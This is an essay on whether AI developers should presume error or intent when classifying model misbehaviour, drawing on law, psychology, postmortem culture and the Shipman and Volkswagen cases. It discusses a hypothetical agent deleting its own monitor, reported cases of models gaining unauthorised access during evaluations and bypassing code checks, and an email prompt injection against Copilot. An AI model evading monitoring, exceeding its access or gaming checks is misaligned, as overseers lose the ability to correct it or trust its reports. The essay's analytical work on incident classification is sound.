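# Should AI labs presume error rather than intent when they classify unexpected model misbehaviour?

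## What does it mean to presume error when an AI model misbehaves?

When an AI model does something harmful that nobody asked for, its developer has to explain what happened, usually in writing and usually before the evidence is complete. The cause may be a fault in the equipment around the model, a mistake by the model, or something the model did even though it registered that its developer would object. Because the first explanation goes out early, a default matters. One option is to presume error, which means treating misbehaviour as a mistake until evidence shows otherwise. This resembles Hanlon's razor, the adage that advises against blaming malice for what a blunder would explain.

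In a hypothetical case, a company sets an AI coding agent to work overnight on a slow web service. By morning the service is faster, partly because the agent, without being told to, has deleted a small program that recorded every command the agent ran and sent the record to the security team.

The agent may have deleted the program because it mistook it for clutter, or because it meant to get rid of its monitor. The deletion looks the same either way. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), discusses a similar deletion. According to the post, if the agent made a mistake, a cheap filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. But if the agent meant to get rid of its monitor, it will find a way round the filter, and the company needs sturdier and more expensive defences.

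The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that can act because it has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and scaffolding, the ordinary code that assembles the model's prompts and passes its requests to the tools. With tools, a model's bad output can become a harmful action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's computer that altered the system until the computer no longer worked. Many agents also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they act. In the overnight case, an engineer would read that text first. She should treat it only as a lead, since the written reasoning does not always match whatever produced the action.

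Her findings go into an incident report, the developer's or investigator's written account of the event. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is a typical example. It describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, and what the company is changing as a result. Ezell and colleagues would like such reports to also include the exact version of the model and the system around it, the tools and what they allowed the agent to do, and the activity logs with private data removed. The developer would keep the complete logs for investigators who request them.

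Engineers read these reports to choose a repair. The owners of the affected systems also read them, as do regulators, journalists and rival developers, whom Anthropic urged to run similar reviews. Most of these people will never see the logs, only the word the developer chose to describe the misbehaviour.

### Where the fault can lie

The company in the example made at least one error itself when it gave the agent permission to delete the program that monitored it. It may also have written the instruction to "remove anything that slows the service down". A fault like this in the setup around the model is an operational failure, and the people who run the system can correct it without changing the model.

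The model's competence is a separate matter. A more capable model might have opened the file and understood what it was for. The model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do across many situations, are separate too. Training may have left it with a habit of finishing the task whatever stands in the way or, much more worryingly, a tendency to escape oversight when it can.

A single deletion can have all of these causes at once. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as a chain of causes, an approach they take from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the organisation's habits down to the individual slip. They sort the causes into system factors (training, standing instructions, scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the available information) and cognitive errors, which are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or executes.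 These categories don't match the ones above, since system factors include both training, which shapes the model's dispositions, and scaffolding, which is part of its surroundings. But under either scheme, finding one cause does not rule out the others.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a security hole in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, as their case study. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The scaffolding did not catch the malicious text, and the assistant had access to an inbox that strangers could write to. Ezell and colleagues leave open that the model either failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own requests or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Public information did not settle which, and Microsoft could close the hole without finding out.

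So classifying an incident as an "operational failure" identifies what the people around the model got wrong, but not whether the model acted as its developer would want in that faulty setup.

### Mistake, knowing violation, misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), gives the best-known definitions of misalignment and mistakes. Misalignment is when the AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer", and a mistake is when the system "did not know" that its output would cause harm the developer did not want. The researchers separate the two because they need different fixes. They recommend addressing mistakes with more capable models, automatic checks on actions, staged release and keeping AI out of extreme-stakes settings. For misalignment, they recommend better oversight in training and,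 if that fails, treating the model like an untrusted insider. They also warn that their areas of risk overlap and do not cover everything.

Shah and colleagues use the word "know" broadly, so the two definitions don't depend entirely on what the model was aware of. A model "knows" the reason for a harmful output if that reason is present in the model or in its training process, even when the model could not put it into words. They call this an intrinsic reason. A lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group because of a learned bias is misaligned on this test, even if nothing in it resembles an awareness of wrongdoing. By contrast, they classify a joke about death as a mistake if the user is at a funeral and has not mentioned it, because the cause of the harm lies outside the system.

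Suppose the agent deleted the monitor because training had rewarded it for fast services and never penalised it for removing safeguards, so that it now removes them without recognising that anyone would object. Most people would call the deletion a mistake, but by the intrinsic-reasons test it is misalignment, because the cause lies in the training. If instead the only description of the monitor was in a document that the agent could not open, the deletion is a mistake in both senses. A developer who writes "mistake" in DeepMind's sense is therefore making a claim about the training as well as the deletion, possibly without noticing.

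*If we had a misalignment warning shot* borrows the terms "misalignment" and "mistake" and narrows them. Misalignment there means a knowing violation, in which the model recognised that an act went against its user's or developer's wishes and did it anyway. A mistake is harm the model caused without recognising that the act was harmful or unwanted.

Even the narrow version combines two questions, whether the model acted deliberately and whether it knowingly violated its developer's wishes. An agent can delete the monitor on purpose, understanding what the program does, and still assume that the engineers would gladly trade it for speed. The post separates these questions in its own investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which sometimes bypassed a code check instead of fixing the errors that the check had found. The investigators concluded that the bypass was deliberate, but they found no substantial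 evidence that the model knew its developer would disapprove.

"Misalignment" can also mean, more broadly, any mismatch between what a model is disposed to do and what its developer intends. Anthropic used the word this way in its September 2026 follow-up assessment of the break-ins, which classed recklessness and biased reasoning as forms of misalignment. In this sense, a model can be misaligned without ever having committed a knowing violation.

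### The rungs that a two-way label leaves out

Recklessness is an old problem for criminal lawyers, who gave up on two-way labels long ago. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, recognises four states of mind. The Code was partly meant to tidy up vocabulary, and according to a teaching text on the *MPC culpability definitions*, it recommends that legislatures drop words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. The list below matches each state of mind with a version of the overnight deletion.

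| State of mind | What the Code requires | The agent's version | Two-way label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A conscious object of causing the result | Deletes the program so that nobody can watch it | Knowing violation |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the result is practically certain | Deletes it for speed, aware that the security team will lose its record and would object | Knowing violation |
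| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Notes that the program may be a safeguard and deletes it without asking | No clear place |
| Negligence | Failure to perceive a risk that one should have perceived | Never opens the file, whose first line explains its purpose | Mistake |

A reckless agent is hard to classify as acting either in error or with intent. It did not know that it was crossing a line, but it had some idea that it might be. If a developer has only those two categories, a presumption of error means the case is classified as error. Under the Model Penal Code, some of these cases would count as knowing rather than reckless, because awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist.

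That exception matters for agents that reason at length before acting. Suppose the agent sees several signs that the program is a safeguard but reasons its way into believing that the program is left over from an old test. If it really believes this, it doesn't know that the program is a safeguard, however bad its reasoning was, but it may still have been reckless or negligent. Under the Code, a mistake of fact is a defence only when it removes the state of mind that the offence requires, so a person can be honestly mistaken and still guilty of an offence for which negligence is enough. When an incident report offers only "mistake" and "intent", readers tend to assume that "mistake" settles the question of fault.

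The top and bottom categories of the ladder also combine cases that differ in important ways. The Code's word "intentionally" covers only purpose, but "knowing violation" covers both purpose and knowledge. It therefore includes both an agent that deletes the monitor to make the service faster and one that deletes it to avoid being watched. The first may well stop once it has another way to make the service fast, while the second has a reason to try again by another route. At the bottom, "mistake" includes both an agent that ignored a plain warning and one that had no warning to read, although the first needs better training and the second needs better documentation.

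The Code was written for people, and whether a language model can have a "conscious object" at all is a separate question. The ladder is still useful as a list of things to look for in a log: whether signs of the risk appeared in what the agent read, whether the agent mentioned them, and whether it went on without checking. Ezell and colleagues similarly define cognitive errors as observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind behind them.

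### Three readings of "presume"

Suppose the company's head of security reads the log and tells her team, "Let's presume it was a mistake." She could mean any of three things.

She might be stating a prior probability: most events like this are mistakes, so this one probably is. A prior moves as evidence comes in. Say that the team starts at 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1. Then it discovers that the agent also erased the record of the deletion, and it judges this ten times as likely from an agent committing a knowing violation as from a confused one. The odds fall to 1.9 to 1, and the probability of a mistake drops to about 66 percent. (The figures are invented; the arithmetic is Bayes' rule.)

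Or she might be assigning a burden of proof, so that nobody writes "knowing violation" in the report until the evidence for it meets some standard. Laudan (2013) understands the presumption of innocence this way in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*. He argues that jurors have to accept that they have so far seen no proof of guilt, but don't have to believe that the defendant is innocent, and could hardly make themselves believe it without evidence. Roughly 80 percent of defendants who go to trial are convicted, so a juror who reasoned from base rates would start out suspecting guilt. On this view, an acquittal leaves open whether the defendant did it.

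A Bayesian commenter on Laudan's essay replied that probability theory can accommodate all this if one separates the prior from how bad each kind of error is. On the commenter's view, if convicting an innocent person is 99 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, jurors should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 99 percent. The commenter also builds the presumption of innocence into the prior, so that jurors start by thinking the defendant is probably innocent, and Laudan does not. But both separate the standard of proof from the estimate of how likely guilt is, and an incident investigator needs to do the same.

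The remaining reading concerns action. The head of security may mean that people should treat the misbehaviour as a mistake for now and get on with the work. Engel (2021), in *Dr Livingstone, I Presume?*, discusses a rule of this form from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Given one fact, you proceed as if another were true, unless or until you have sufficient reason to believe that it is not. The stock example is that courts treat a person missing for seven years as dead. Such rules are for situations where somebody has to act but the information is missing or contradictory. Engel argues that they cannot rest on convention alone, because a presumption needs some tie to evidence to be correct or incorrect. But he agrees that presuming is different from believing, since a person can have rather low confidence in a claim and still be right to presume it.

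The team that puts the chance of a mistake at 66 percent accepts the presumption as a prior, because it thinks a mistake is more likely than not. It also accepts the presumption as a burden of proof, because a one-in-three chance of a knowing violation would not justify that verdict under any sensible standard. But it can reject the presumption as a guide to action, because a one-in-three chance that the agent deliberately removed its monitor is an excellent reason to take away the agent's permissions immediately. A colleague who puts the chance of a knowing violation at 80 percent would reject the presumption as a prior, but she could still agree with the other two decisions. She would take away the permissions, and she would have to keep the accusation out of the report if the standard of proof were 95 percent.

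Unlike the other two labels, the provisional one can affect what evidence survives. Investigators may need to rerun the episode to find out why the agent acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that they can do this only if the company has kept at least the full message history and a snapshot of the files. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic by default stored its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. If the team treats the deletion as a mistake, installs the filter and lets the logs expire on schedule, it will have no evidence left that could overturn the presumption.

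## Is Hanlon's razor good advice?

The usual wording of Hanlon's razor is "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." It comes from a joke book, which the blog post *The origins of Hanlon's Razor* identifies as Arthur Bloch's *Murphy's Law Book Two* (1980, p. 52). Robert J. Hanlon of Scranton, Pennsylvania, wrote the saying, according to a friend of his whose email appears in an earlier post, *Hanlon's Razor* (2001). Hanlon had entered a contest for readers' own laws. The name plays on Ockham's razor, the rule of thumb that favours simple explanations.

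The words "adequately explained" limit Hanlon's razor to cases where stupidity would account for what happened, so nobody has to ignore evidence of malice. In the overnight case, a mix-up and an attempt to escape oversight would both explain the deletion, so under the razor the engineers should prefer the mix-up. But if the agent also erased the record of the deletion, they would have to assume a second, unrelated mistake to explain both actions as error.

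You can explain almost anything as a blunder if you assume enough mistakes. So if "adequately explained" in Hanlon's razor means only that some mistake could have produced the result, evidence will almost never establish malice. A more sensible reading is that a mistake must explain the details about as well as malice would. But then the evidence favours neither explanation, and by Bayes' rule it leaves the odds about the same. Choosing "mistake" is the better bet only if mistakes were more likely to begin with, and the maxim gives no reason to think they were.

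### Sharpening the maxim

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne and the psychologist Peter Ditto examined the maxim in *Hanlon's Razor* (2021) and knew of no earlier scholarly work on it. They read both of its key terms broadly. "Stupidity" covers any epistemic defect, meaning a shortcoming in what people know or how they reason. This includes poor reasoning, misinformation, a lapse of attention, and circumstances that would mislead even someone who reasoned perfectly. "Malice" covers any moral defect, including prejudice, pride and lack of empathy as well as cruelty.

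They also restrict the razor to errors that either a moral or an epistemic defect could plausibly explain, which excludes botching a sum or seeing nothing wrong with torturing people for fun. Within those limits, their sharpened rule is that one should not attribute an error to a moral defect if an epistemic defect explains it adequately. Evidence can overturn this presumption. An "error" here is whatever the person using the razor takes to be one, so that person may be the one who is wrong.

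Ballantyne and Ditto consider two defences of the razor. One is that it makes people's judgments more accurate, which treats the razor as a claim about probability. The other is that it makes people more charitable, and so easier to get along with, even when the charitable judgment is false. This defence treats the razor as a rule for how to behave.

### Do people see too much intent?

The accuracy defence starts from the claim that people are too quick to moralise. Ballantyne and Ditto accept this for disputes, citing a good deal of psychology. In one study of moral and political disagreements, people tended to attribute self-interest and other bad motives to their opponents, and those most involved in the issue did so most. In another, people thought their own group was motivated more by love for its own side than by hatred, and rival groups more by hatred.

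The bias may go beyond disputes. Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, proposed that people judge every action to be intentional by default and need extra thought to see it as an accident. Her participants had either 2.4 or five seconds to read a short sentence such as "She broke the vase" and decide whether people generally do such things on purpose or by accident. For acts that are usually accidental, the hurried group chose "on purpose" 22 percent of the time and the unhurried group 15 percent, according to Eisenkoeck's (2019) summary in *Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action*. When Rosset asked people to describe the same events in their own words, without reminding them that an accident was possible, they tended to describe deliberate acts, even for the vase.

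Other researchers have had mixed results with the time-pressure effect. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones*, found that hurried participants were no more likely to see ambiguous actions as intentional. Participants also judged unintentional actions faster and more consistently, the opposite of what one would expect if "accident" took extra thought. Eisenkoeck considers this a partial replication, because a difference did appear when the researchers pooled all the ambiguous sentences, and their sample was fairly small. She repeated the experiment online with 294 people, who judged ambiguous actions intentional 32 percent of the time under time pressure and 27 percent without it. In the rest of her thesis, she found no support for Rosset's theory of why the effect occurs. Time pressure probably does have an effect, but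 it is small and may not apply to an incident team with a week to read the logs.

### Foreseen harm and bad outcomes

The best-known experiment on judgments of intent concerns harm that somebody foresees but does not aim at. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In the first, a company chairman approves a new programme after hearing that it will raise profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make money. The second story is the same, except that "help" replaces "harm". Of those who read about harm, 82 percent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 percent of the others said he had helped it intentionally, although he was equally indifferent in both stories.

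Knobe found the same pattern when he gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When the lieutenant's order sent the soldiers into the line of fire, 77 percent said he had put them there intentionally, but when it took them out of danger, 70 percent said he had not done so intentionally. Across both experiments, the more praise or blame people assigned, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional.

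Legal training does not seem to remove the asymmetry. For *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects* (2017), Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde gave the chairman story to 36 professional judges in France. 86 percent said that he had harmed the environment intentionally, against 11 percent for helping it. Another 32 judges read about a mayor who builds a road without caring about the local wildlife. The work disturbs the animals temporarily in one version and kills them in the other. On a seven-point scale, the judges' agreement that the mayor had harmed the environment intentionally averaged 3.3 when the animals recovered and 5.2 when they died.

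Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether this is a bias. Some think that wanting to blame someone distorts people's view of what that person intended. Others think that people are using the concept of intention competently, for instance because knowingly breaking a norm is evidence about someone's state of mind. Knobe noted that two of his critics accepted his finding about how people use the word "intentionally". Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde argue that the result of their second experiment is harder to defend as competence, since it would be strange if breaking a vase became more intentional the more the vase was worth. That seems right. An engineer with the same habit would read more intent into the deletion of the monitor if the lost records turned out to be valuable, even though the agent's log was the same.

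Ballantyne and Ditto count research on this side-effect asymmetry as evidence that people attribute too much malice. It is weak evidence for the razor because the chairman knew what the programme would do, so his critics were not mistaking ignorance for malice. The experiment is more useful as a warning about the word "intentional". Many people will call a harm intentional when the person responsible merely foresaw it, while others take the word to mean that the person wanted the harm. If a lab describes a model's action as "intentional" in an incident report, readers will therefore interpret the description in different ways.

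### When does correcting a bias help?

Even a well-established bias in human judges would not show that error is the more likely cause of an incident. The razor changes verdicts of "malice" to "mistake", which corrects any that were wrong but introduces a mistake wherever the original verdict was right. So if both kinds of misclassification count equally, the razor improves accuracy only when more than half of the verdicts it overturns were wrong.

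As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 incidents are malicious, and that a biased judge identifies all 100 but also labels 70 innocent cases malicious. If she adopts the razor and calls every case a mistake, she will make 100 errors instead of 70. But if only 30 of the 1,000 are malicious, and she again catches all of them and mislabels 70 innocent cases, the razor reduces her errors from 70 to 30. She is equally biased in both situations, but in the first the razor overcorrects. To tell which situation she is in, she needs to know how common malice is, and experiments on human judges don't measure that.

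Rosset's vase sentences show that verdicts shift when people have less time, but they can't supply the answer because they describe no actual event that a participant could get right or wrong. A 2014 video experiment by Moore and Pope, which Eisenkoeck describes, did have a correct answer. Participants watched 24 clips of a finger strapped to a key. The researchers told them that the person sometimes pressed the key and that a hidden pulley sometimes pulled it down. In fact the pulley caused every movement, yet participants judged 64 percent of them to be intentional. The razor would have corrected all of those judgments, but only because the researchers had included no deliberate movements.

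The size of the bias also varies from person to person. In *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, Tidoni, Merritt, Adeyemi and colleagues (2025) returned to the finger and the pulling device, and participants reported different strategies for inferring intent. Psychologists have studied such differences most closely in hostile attribution bias, the tendency to read an ambiguous provocation as hostile. This bias is associated with aggression in children. *Rumination Mediates the Relation of Hostile Attribution to Psychological Maladjustment* cites a meta-analysis of 219 results that found a small to moderate average association (a standardised effect of 0.33). Programmes that target the bias reduce aggression, though often only slightly, according to *Association between free thyroxine and aggression*. A rule strong enough to correct habitually suspicious people would make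 trusting people too trusting.

Ballantyne and Ditto reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. The razor would improve accuracy across disputes in general only if stupidity were more common than malice, and they see no reason to assume it is. Often one side of a dispute is right, and its critics are explaining an error that never happened. Some wrongs, such as Pol Pot's genocide in Cambodia, come from malice. Others come from both malice and stupidity. They give the example of Richard Nixon's directive, plausibly both corrupt and foolish, that led to the break-in at the office of a whistleblower's psychiatrist. They add that warning people about a bias often fails to remove it and can backfire.

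### Charity and its limits

According to the charity defence, people cooperate less when they believe their opponents want bad things. Using the razor helps them remember that their opponents may share most of their goals but have the facts wrong. Ballantyne and Ditto find this plausible, but they suspect that people like the razor partly because thinking of their opponents as dim rather than evil lets them feel both clever and generous.

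They doubt that the effect is dependable. Some people would rather be thought wicked than stupid. The angriest partisans, who most need the razor, are the least likely to use it, because condemning the other side feels right to them. Stupidity can itself look like a moral failing, as it did to many people who saw others refuse to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Even keeping both explanations in mind can do harm, since psychologists have found that people who are unsure of someone's motives trust and like that person less.

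A more serious problem is that people with bad motives have a reason to feign ignorance if they know it will get them the benefit of the doubt. Here the two defences diverge, because the charity that makes cooperation possible also leaves the charitable person open to exploitation.

Ballantyne and Ditto also point out that the razor directs attention away from the person using it. People often cannot imagine how someone else arrived at a belief, so they look for an innocent explanation, find none, and conclude that the other person must be acting in bad faith. In other cases, they are the ones who are wrong, and the razor makes them more confident. Ballantyne and Ditto suggest a further rule that people should not attribute someone's error to a moral or epistemic defect before seriously examining their own defects.

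Ballantyne and Ditto leave open whether the razor is good advice. Following it means fewer false accusations but more missed malice, and it doesn't make anyone better at telling malice from error. They contrast two extreme policies. One is Joe Biden's resolution to question other politicians' judgment but never their motives. He adopted it as a young senator, after despising Jesse Helms for opposing a disability bill and then learning from a colleague that Helms had adopted a disabled boy. The other comes from a humorous 1973 essay on swimming with sharks, which recommends assuming that every unidentified fish is a shark. Ballantyne and Ditto think that sensible people adjust between these extremes as the stakes change, and that no fixed rule can do this for them. They leave to future research whether and how thinking about the razor changes people's judgments, and in which kinds of conflict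 it helps.

### What carries over to machines

The accuracy defence applies to AI incidents only if people see too much intent in AI systems. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) comes close to testing this. In its first experiment, 50 participants read about a user who asks an AI system to make money. The system hacks bank accounts to do so, which the user never suggested. Participants rated the AI as more of a cause of the losses than the user (80 against 42 on average) and as more blameworthy (78 against 45). They also thought the AI was better able to foresee the harm.

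These results suggest that people won't excuse a system just because it is a machine. But they don't show that people attribute too much intent to it. The experiment measured causation, blame and foreseeability, and a person can blame a system for being dangerous without thinking it knew it was doing wrong. The AI in the story also chose the harmful method, so the harsher ratings may be fair. A better test would measure perceived intent directly and compare the AI with a human employee who did the same thing. It would also need a case in which the experimenters knew the right answer, as Moore and Pope did with the pulley.

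Even if the public sees too much intent in AI, developers might not. The research on disputes concerns how people judge opponents, but a developer's relationship to its own model is more like people's relationship to their own group, whose motives they judge generously. This is a guess, since no experiment described here tested developers. If it is right, Hanlon's razor would make developers even more inclined to attribute their models' misbehaviour to error.

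The charity defence hardly applies to machines. Charity helps people who have to live together stay civil and compromise, and an engineer investigating a deletion is not trying to compromise with the agent. The problem of exploitation does still apply. If the agent knowingly removed its monitor, a single line in its log about "clearing out old files" could be enough to get the deletion labelled a "mistake", at least on a lenient reading of "adequately". The rule about examining oneself also applies, and it may be the most useful part of the discussion for a developer. Before the company decides what was wrong with the agent, it should check what instructions and permissions it gave the agent.

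A more serious problem with the razor is that most reported misbehaviour by models is neither malicious nor stupid. An agent that deletes the monitor to speed up the service, despite noting that the security team would object, acts without ill will and hasn't misunderstood anything. Ruling out malice in such a case doesn't show that the agent made a mistake, though the razor makes it easy to assume so.

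Ballantyne and Ditto's broad definitions don't solve this. They count bad reasoning as a form of stupidity, so an agent that talks itself into believing that the monitor is obsolete would get the benefit of the doubt under the razor but would count as misaligned under Anthropic's broader usage.

A version of the razor for models would need different terms. Under one possible version, investigators wouldn't conclude that a model registered an objection and went ahead anyway if the log could be explained just as well by its never having registered one. Investigators can at least look for signs of an objection, but this version still doesn't cover the reckless agent.

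## What happened when human institutions presumed error, or intent?

Many organisations presume error when something goes wrong at work, mainly because investigators need information that only the people involved can give them, and people who expect punishment keep quiet. This argument has little to do with how common malice is, and it has shaped much of safety practice in software, medicine and aviation. But institutions have also missed murder and fraud after settling on an innocent explanation, and have jailed innocent people after concluding that they had committed crimes.

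### Blameless postmortems and just culture

When a software service fails, its engineers often write a postmortem, which records what happened, why, and what they will change. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in a handbook on running large computer systems, recommends making these documents blameless. Engineers writing one assume that everyone involved "had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had". They ask why someone had the wrong information, because a company can't "fix" people but can fix its manuals and tools. In one of Google's examples, an engineer released a thoroughly tested update that still took down a critical service, then reversed it within four minutes. His colleagues awarded him two bonuses, and the audience at a company-wide meeting applauded him.

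John Allspaw described a similar policy at Etsy, an online marketplace, on his blog, Kitchen Soap (2013). He argued against the view that errors come from bad employees, whom the company should fire or retrain, because he thinks it starts a cycle. When an engineer contributes to a failure, her managers punish or shame her. Engineers then trust their managers less and stop giving details, so the managers know less about how people actually do the work, and further errors become more likely. Google credits its own postmortems with reducing outages but gives no figures, so the case for these policies rests mainly on how plausible Allspaw's mechanism is.

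If the writers of a postmortem assume good intentions, they have nowhere to record that somebody caused the outage on purpose. Allspaw doesn't want to let everyone off the hook, and he recommends a "just culture", which tries to balance safety with accountability. The British psychologist James Reason did much to develop this idea. He also sorted unsafe acts into types, which the overnight agent can illustrate:

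- A slip or lapse is a failure to carry out a sound plan. The agent means to delete a temporary file and types the wrong name.
- A mistake is a faulty plan that someone carries out correctly. The agent deletes the monitor because it has taken it for clutter.
- A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without any wish to do harm. The agent knows that the security team would object, and deletes the monitor anyway to save time.
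- Sabotage is a deliberate act by someone who wants the damage.

What Reason calls slips, lapses and mistakes are all mistakes in AI researchers' sense of the word. His category of violations is more useful here, because it shows that safety researchers have long recognised that someone can knowingly break a rule and mean no harm.

Reason also proposed a series of questions for deciding whether someone deserves blame. Managers first ask whether the person intended the act and its consequences. They then ask about drink, drugs or illness, and whether the person knowingly broke a workable rule. Next they apply the substitution test, which Reason took from the aviation researcher Neil Johnston. They imagine an equally competent and well-motivated colleague in the same position, with the same information. If that colleague might well have done the same thing, punishing the individual won't help,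 because the next person will do it too.

A manager who follows this order looks for signs of intent before she applies the substitution test. Just culture therefore protects people who made honest errors without first assuming that everyone did.

### How aviation separates safety from blame

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating air accidents in Annex 13. Under the 2024 edition, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Each country must have an investigation authority independent of anyone who could interfere with its objectivity, and must keep the safety investigation separate from any court case.

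The rules require countries to preserve evidence that might otherwise disappear. They also forbid countries to release cockpit voice recordings or witness statements for purposes other than the investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefits outweigh the likely harm to future investigations. ICAO's reason, like Allspaw's, is that people may stop speaking openly to investigators if courts and newspapers get hold of this material.

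Annex 13 also covers the possibility that a crash was deliberate. As soon as the lead investigator knows or suspects that "unlawful interference", such as hijacking or sabotage, was involved, they must make sure that the security authorities know. South Africa's *Civil Aviation Regulations* (2011) require that the police know too, and that the suspicion be reasonable.

The investigator needs only a suspicion to pass the matter on, and doesn't have to prove or publish it. The safety investigators can keep looking for the physical cause while somebody else looks for a crime, and they must reopen their investigation if significant new evidence appears later. Aviation investigators can therefore avoid assigning blame without presuming error, because a different body handles the question of intent.

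### Two innocent explanations that were wrong

In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, told the coroner that too many of Harold Shipman's patients were dying. Shipman ran a one-doctor practice across the road. The Shipman Inquiry's *Second Report* (2003) reconstructs how the police responded.

Reynolds had good evidence. Her practice had 9,500 patients, 14 of whom had died in three months. Shipman had about a third as many patients, so at the same rate about five of his would have died. But Reynolds knew that 16 had been cremated, a figure that left out burials and most hospital deaths. The dead were typically elderly women who had not seemed ill and were found at home, fully dressed, often by Shipman. The coroner told the police that either Shipman was a caring doctor who kept his old and sick patients out of hospital, or he was killing them.

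Reynolds had told David Smith, the detective in charge, that the bodies of two patients were still with funeral directors. Smith never raised this with the coroner, and the cremations went ahead on 25 and 30 March. The Inquiry concluded that toxicology tests would have found morphine.

Smith relied instead on Alan Banks, a medical adviser at the local health authority, who knew and respected Shipman. Banks examined the records of 14 dead patients. Thirteen were women, twelve had died at home, and Shipman had been there around the time of death in ten cases. Banks expected a real pattern to show every suspicious feature in every death, so when some deaths lacked some of the features, he concluded that there was no pattern. If anything struck him as odd, he "immediately found an innocent explanation for it". Smith didn't check the national criminal database. The Inquiry thought he had probably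 assumed that a man like Shipman would have no convictions. Shipman had several from the 1970s, for drug offences involving dishonesty.

Smith closed the case on 17 April, and Shipman killed three more patients by the end of June. The last was Kathleen Grundy, whose daughter then told the police that somebody had forged her mother's will, which left everything to Shipman. The police exhumed Grundy's body and found morphine. The Inquiry estimated that he had killed about 250 people, according to The Health Foundation.

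Shipman's behaviour during the investigation was misleading too. An undertaker who trusted him went to tell him about the gossip, and Shipman calmly offered to show his records to anyone who was concerned. The undertaker left reassured. The Inquiry believed this visit made Shipman stop killing for a few weeks. Someone who knows he is under suspicion can behave well for a while, so good behaviour soon after an accusation is weak evidence of innocence.

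The police were then equally charitable to their own detective. Smith wrote no report at the time and later played down what Reynolds had told him. Senior officers nevertheless accepted his accounts for more than three years and judged the investigation "appropriate at that time". They conceded that it had serious flaws only in 2002, when the public inquiry was about to hear the evidence. The Inquiry's chair, Dame Janet Smith, wrote that many other people would have failed in the same position. On the substitution test, that would point to a fault in how the police assigned and supervised the case, and she criticised the detective's superior for giving it to someone without the right experience. But she also held the detective responsible for his own failures and strongly criticised him for lying about them.

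Volkswagen also offered its regulators an innocent explanation, but they tested it. Road tests by West Virginia University raised the first doubts about the company's diesel cars, which emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory (Kotrba, *US EPA busts VW on diesel emissions cheat device; VW responds*, 2015). When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) asked why, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in late 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars to fix the problems.

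If the explanation had been true, the repaired cars should have met the legal limit. CARB tested some of them and found that emissions had fallen slightly but were still too high, according to a summary of its findings on the blog Angry Bear. The regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen could account for the difference. The company admitted on 3 September 2015 that the cars contained a "defeat device", according to a letter from CARB (2015). This software detected an official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only while the test lasted. In normal driving, the roughly 590,000 cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

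Volkswagen engineers had planned the software from about 2006, after realising that their new engine could not satisfy both customers and the stricter American emissions standards. Prosecutors claimed that a Volkswagen manager knew the real cause while he was discussing the discrepancy with regulators, Auto Dealer Today reports. The company agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and to obstructing justice by destroying documents, according to the US Department of Justice.

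The innocent explanation delayed the regulators by about a year, during which Volkswagen recalled cars for a repair that could not work. Unlike in Shipman's case, it didn't end the search, because CARB measured whether the repair had worked. A developer that blames an agent's misbehaviour on a confusing instruction can likewise correct the instruction and check whether the misbehaviour stops. It should also vary the test, because Volkswagen's cars passed every test that their software recognised.

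### EgyptAir 990

On 31 October 1999, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt was responsible for the investigation under Annex 13, but asked the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to take it over. The two countries never agreed on the cause.

NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) attributes the crash to the relief first officer, the co-pilot from the flight's second crew. He was alone in the cockpit when he disconnected the autopilot and cut the engines to idle, and the plane went into a dive. He quietly repeated "I rely on God" and did not call for help. When the captain rushed back and asked what was happening, he didn't answer. The captain tried to pull the nose up while the first officer pushed it down and shut off the engines. The investigators found no mechanical failure that matched the flight data. They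 studied four possible failures in depth and concluded that the pilots could have recovered from any of them.

The NTSB stated that the first officer's control inputs caused the crash, but it did not call the crash a suicide and said it had not determined the reason for the inputs.

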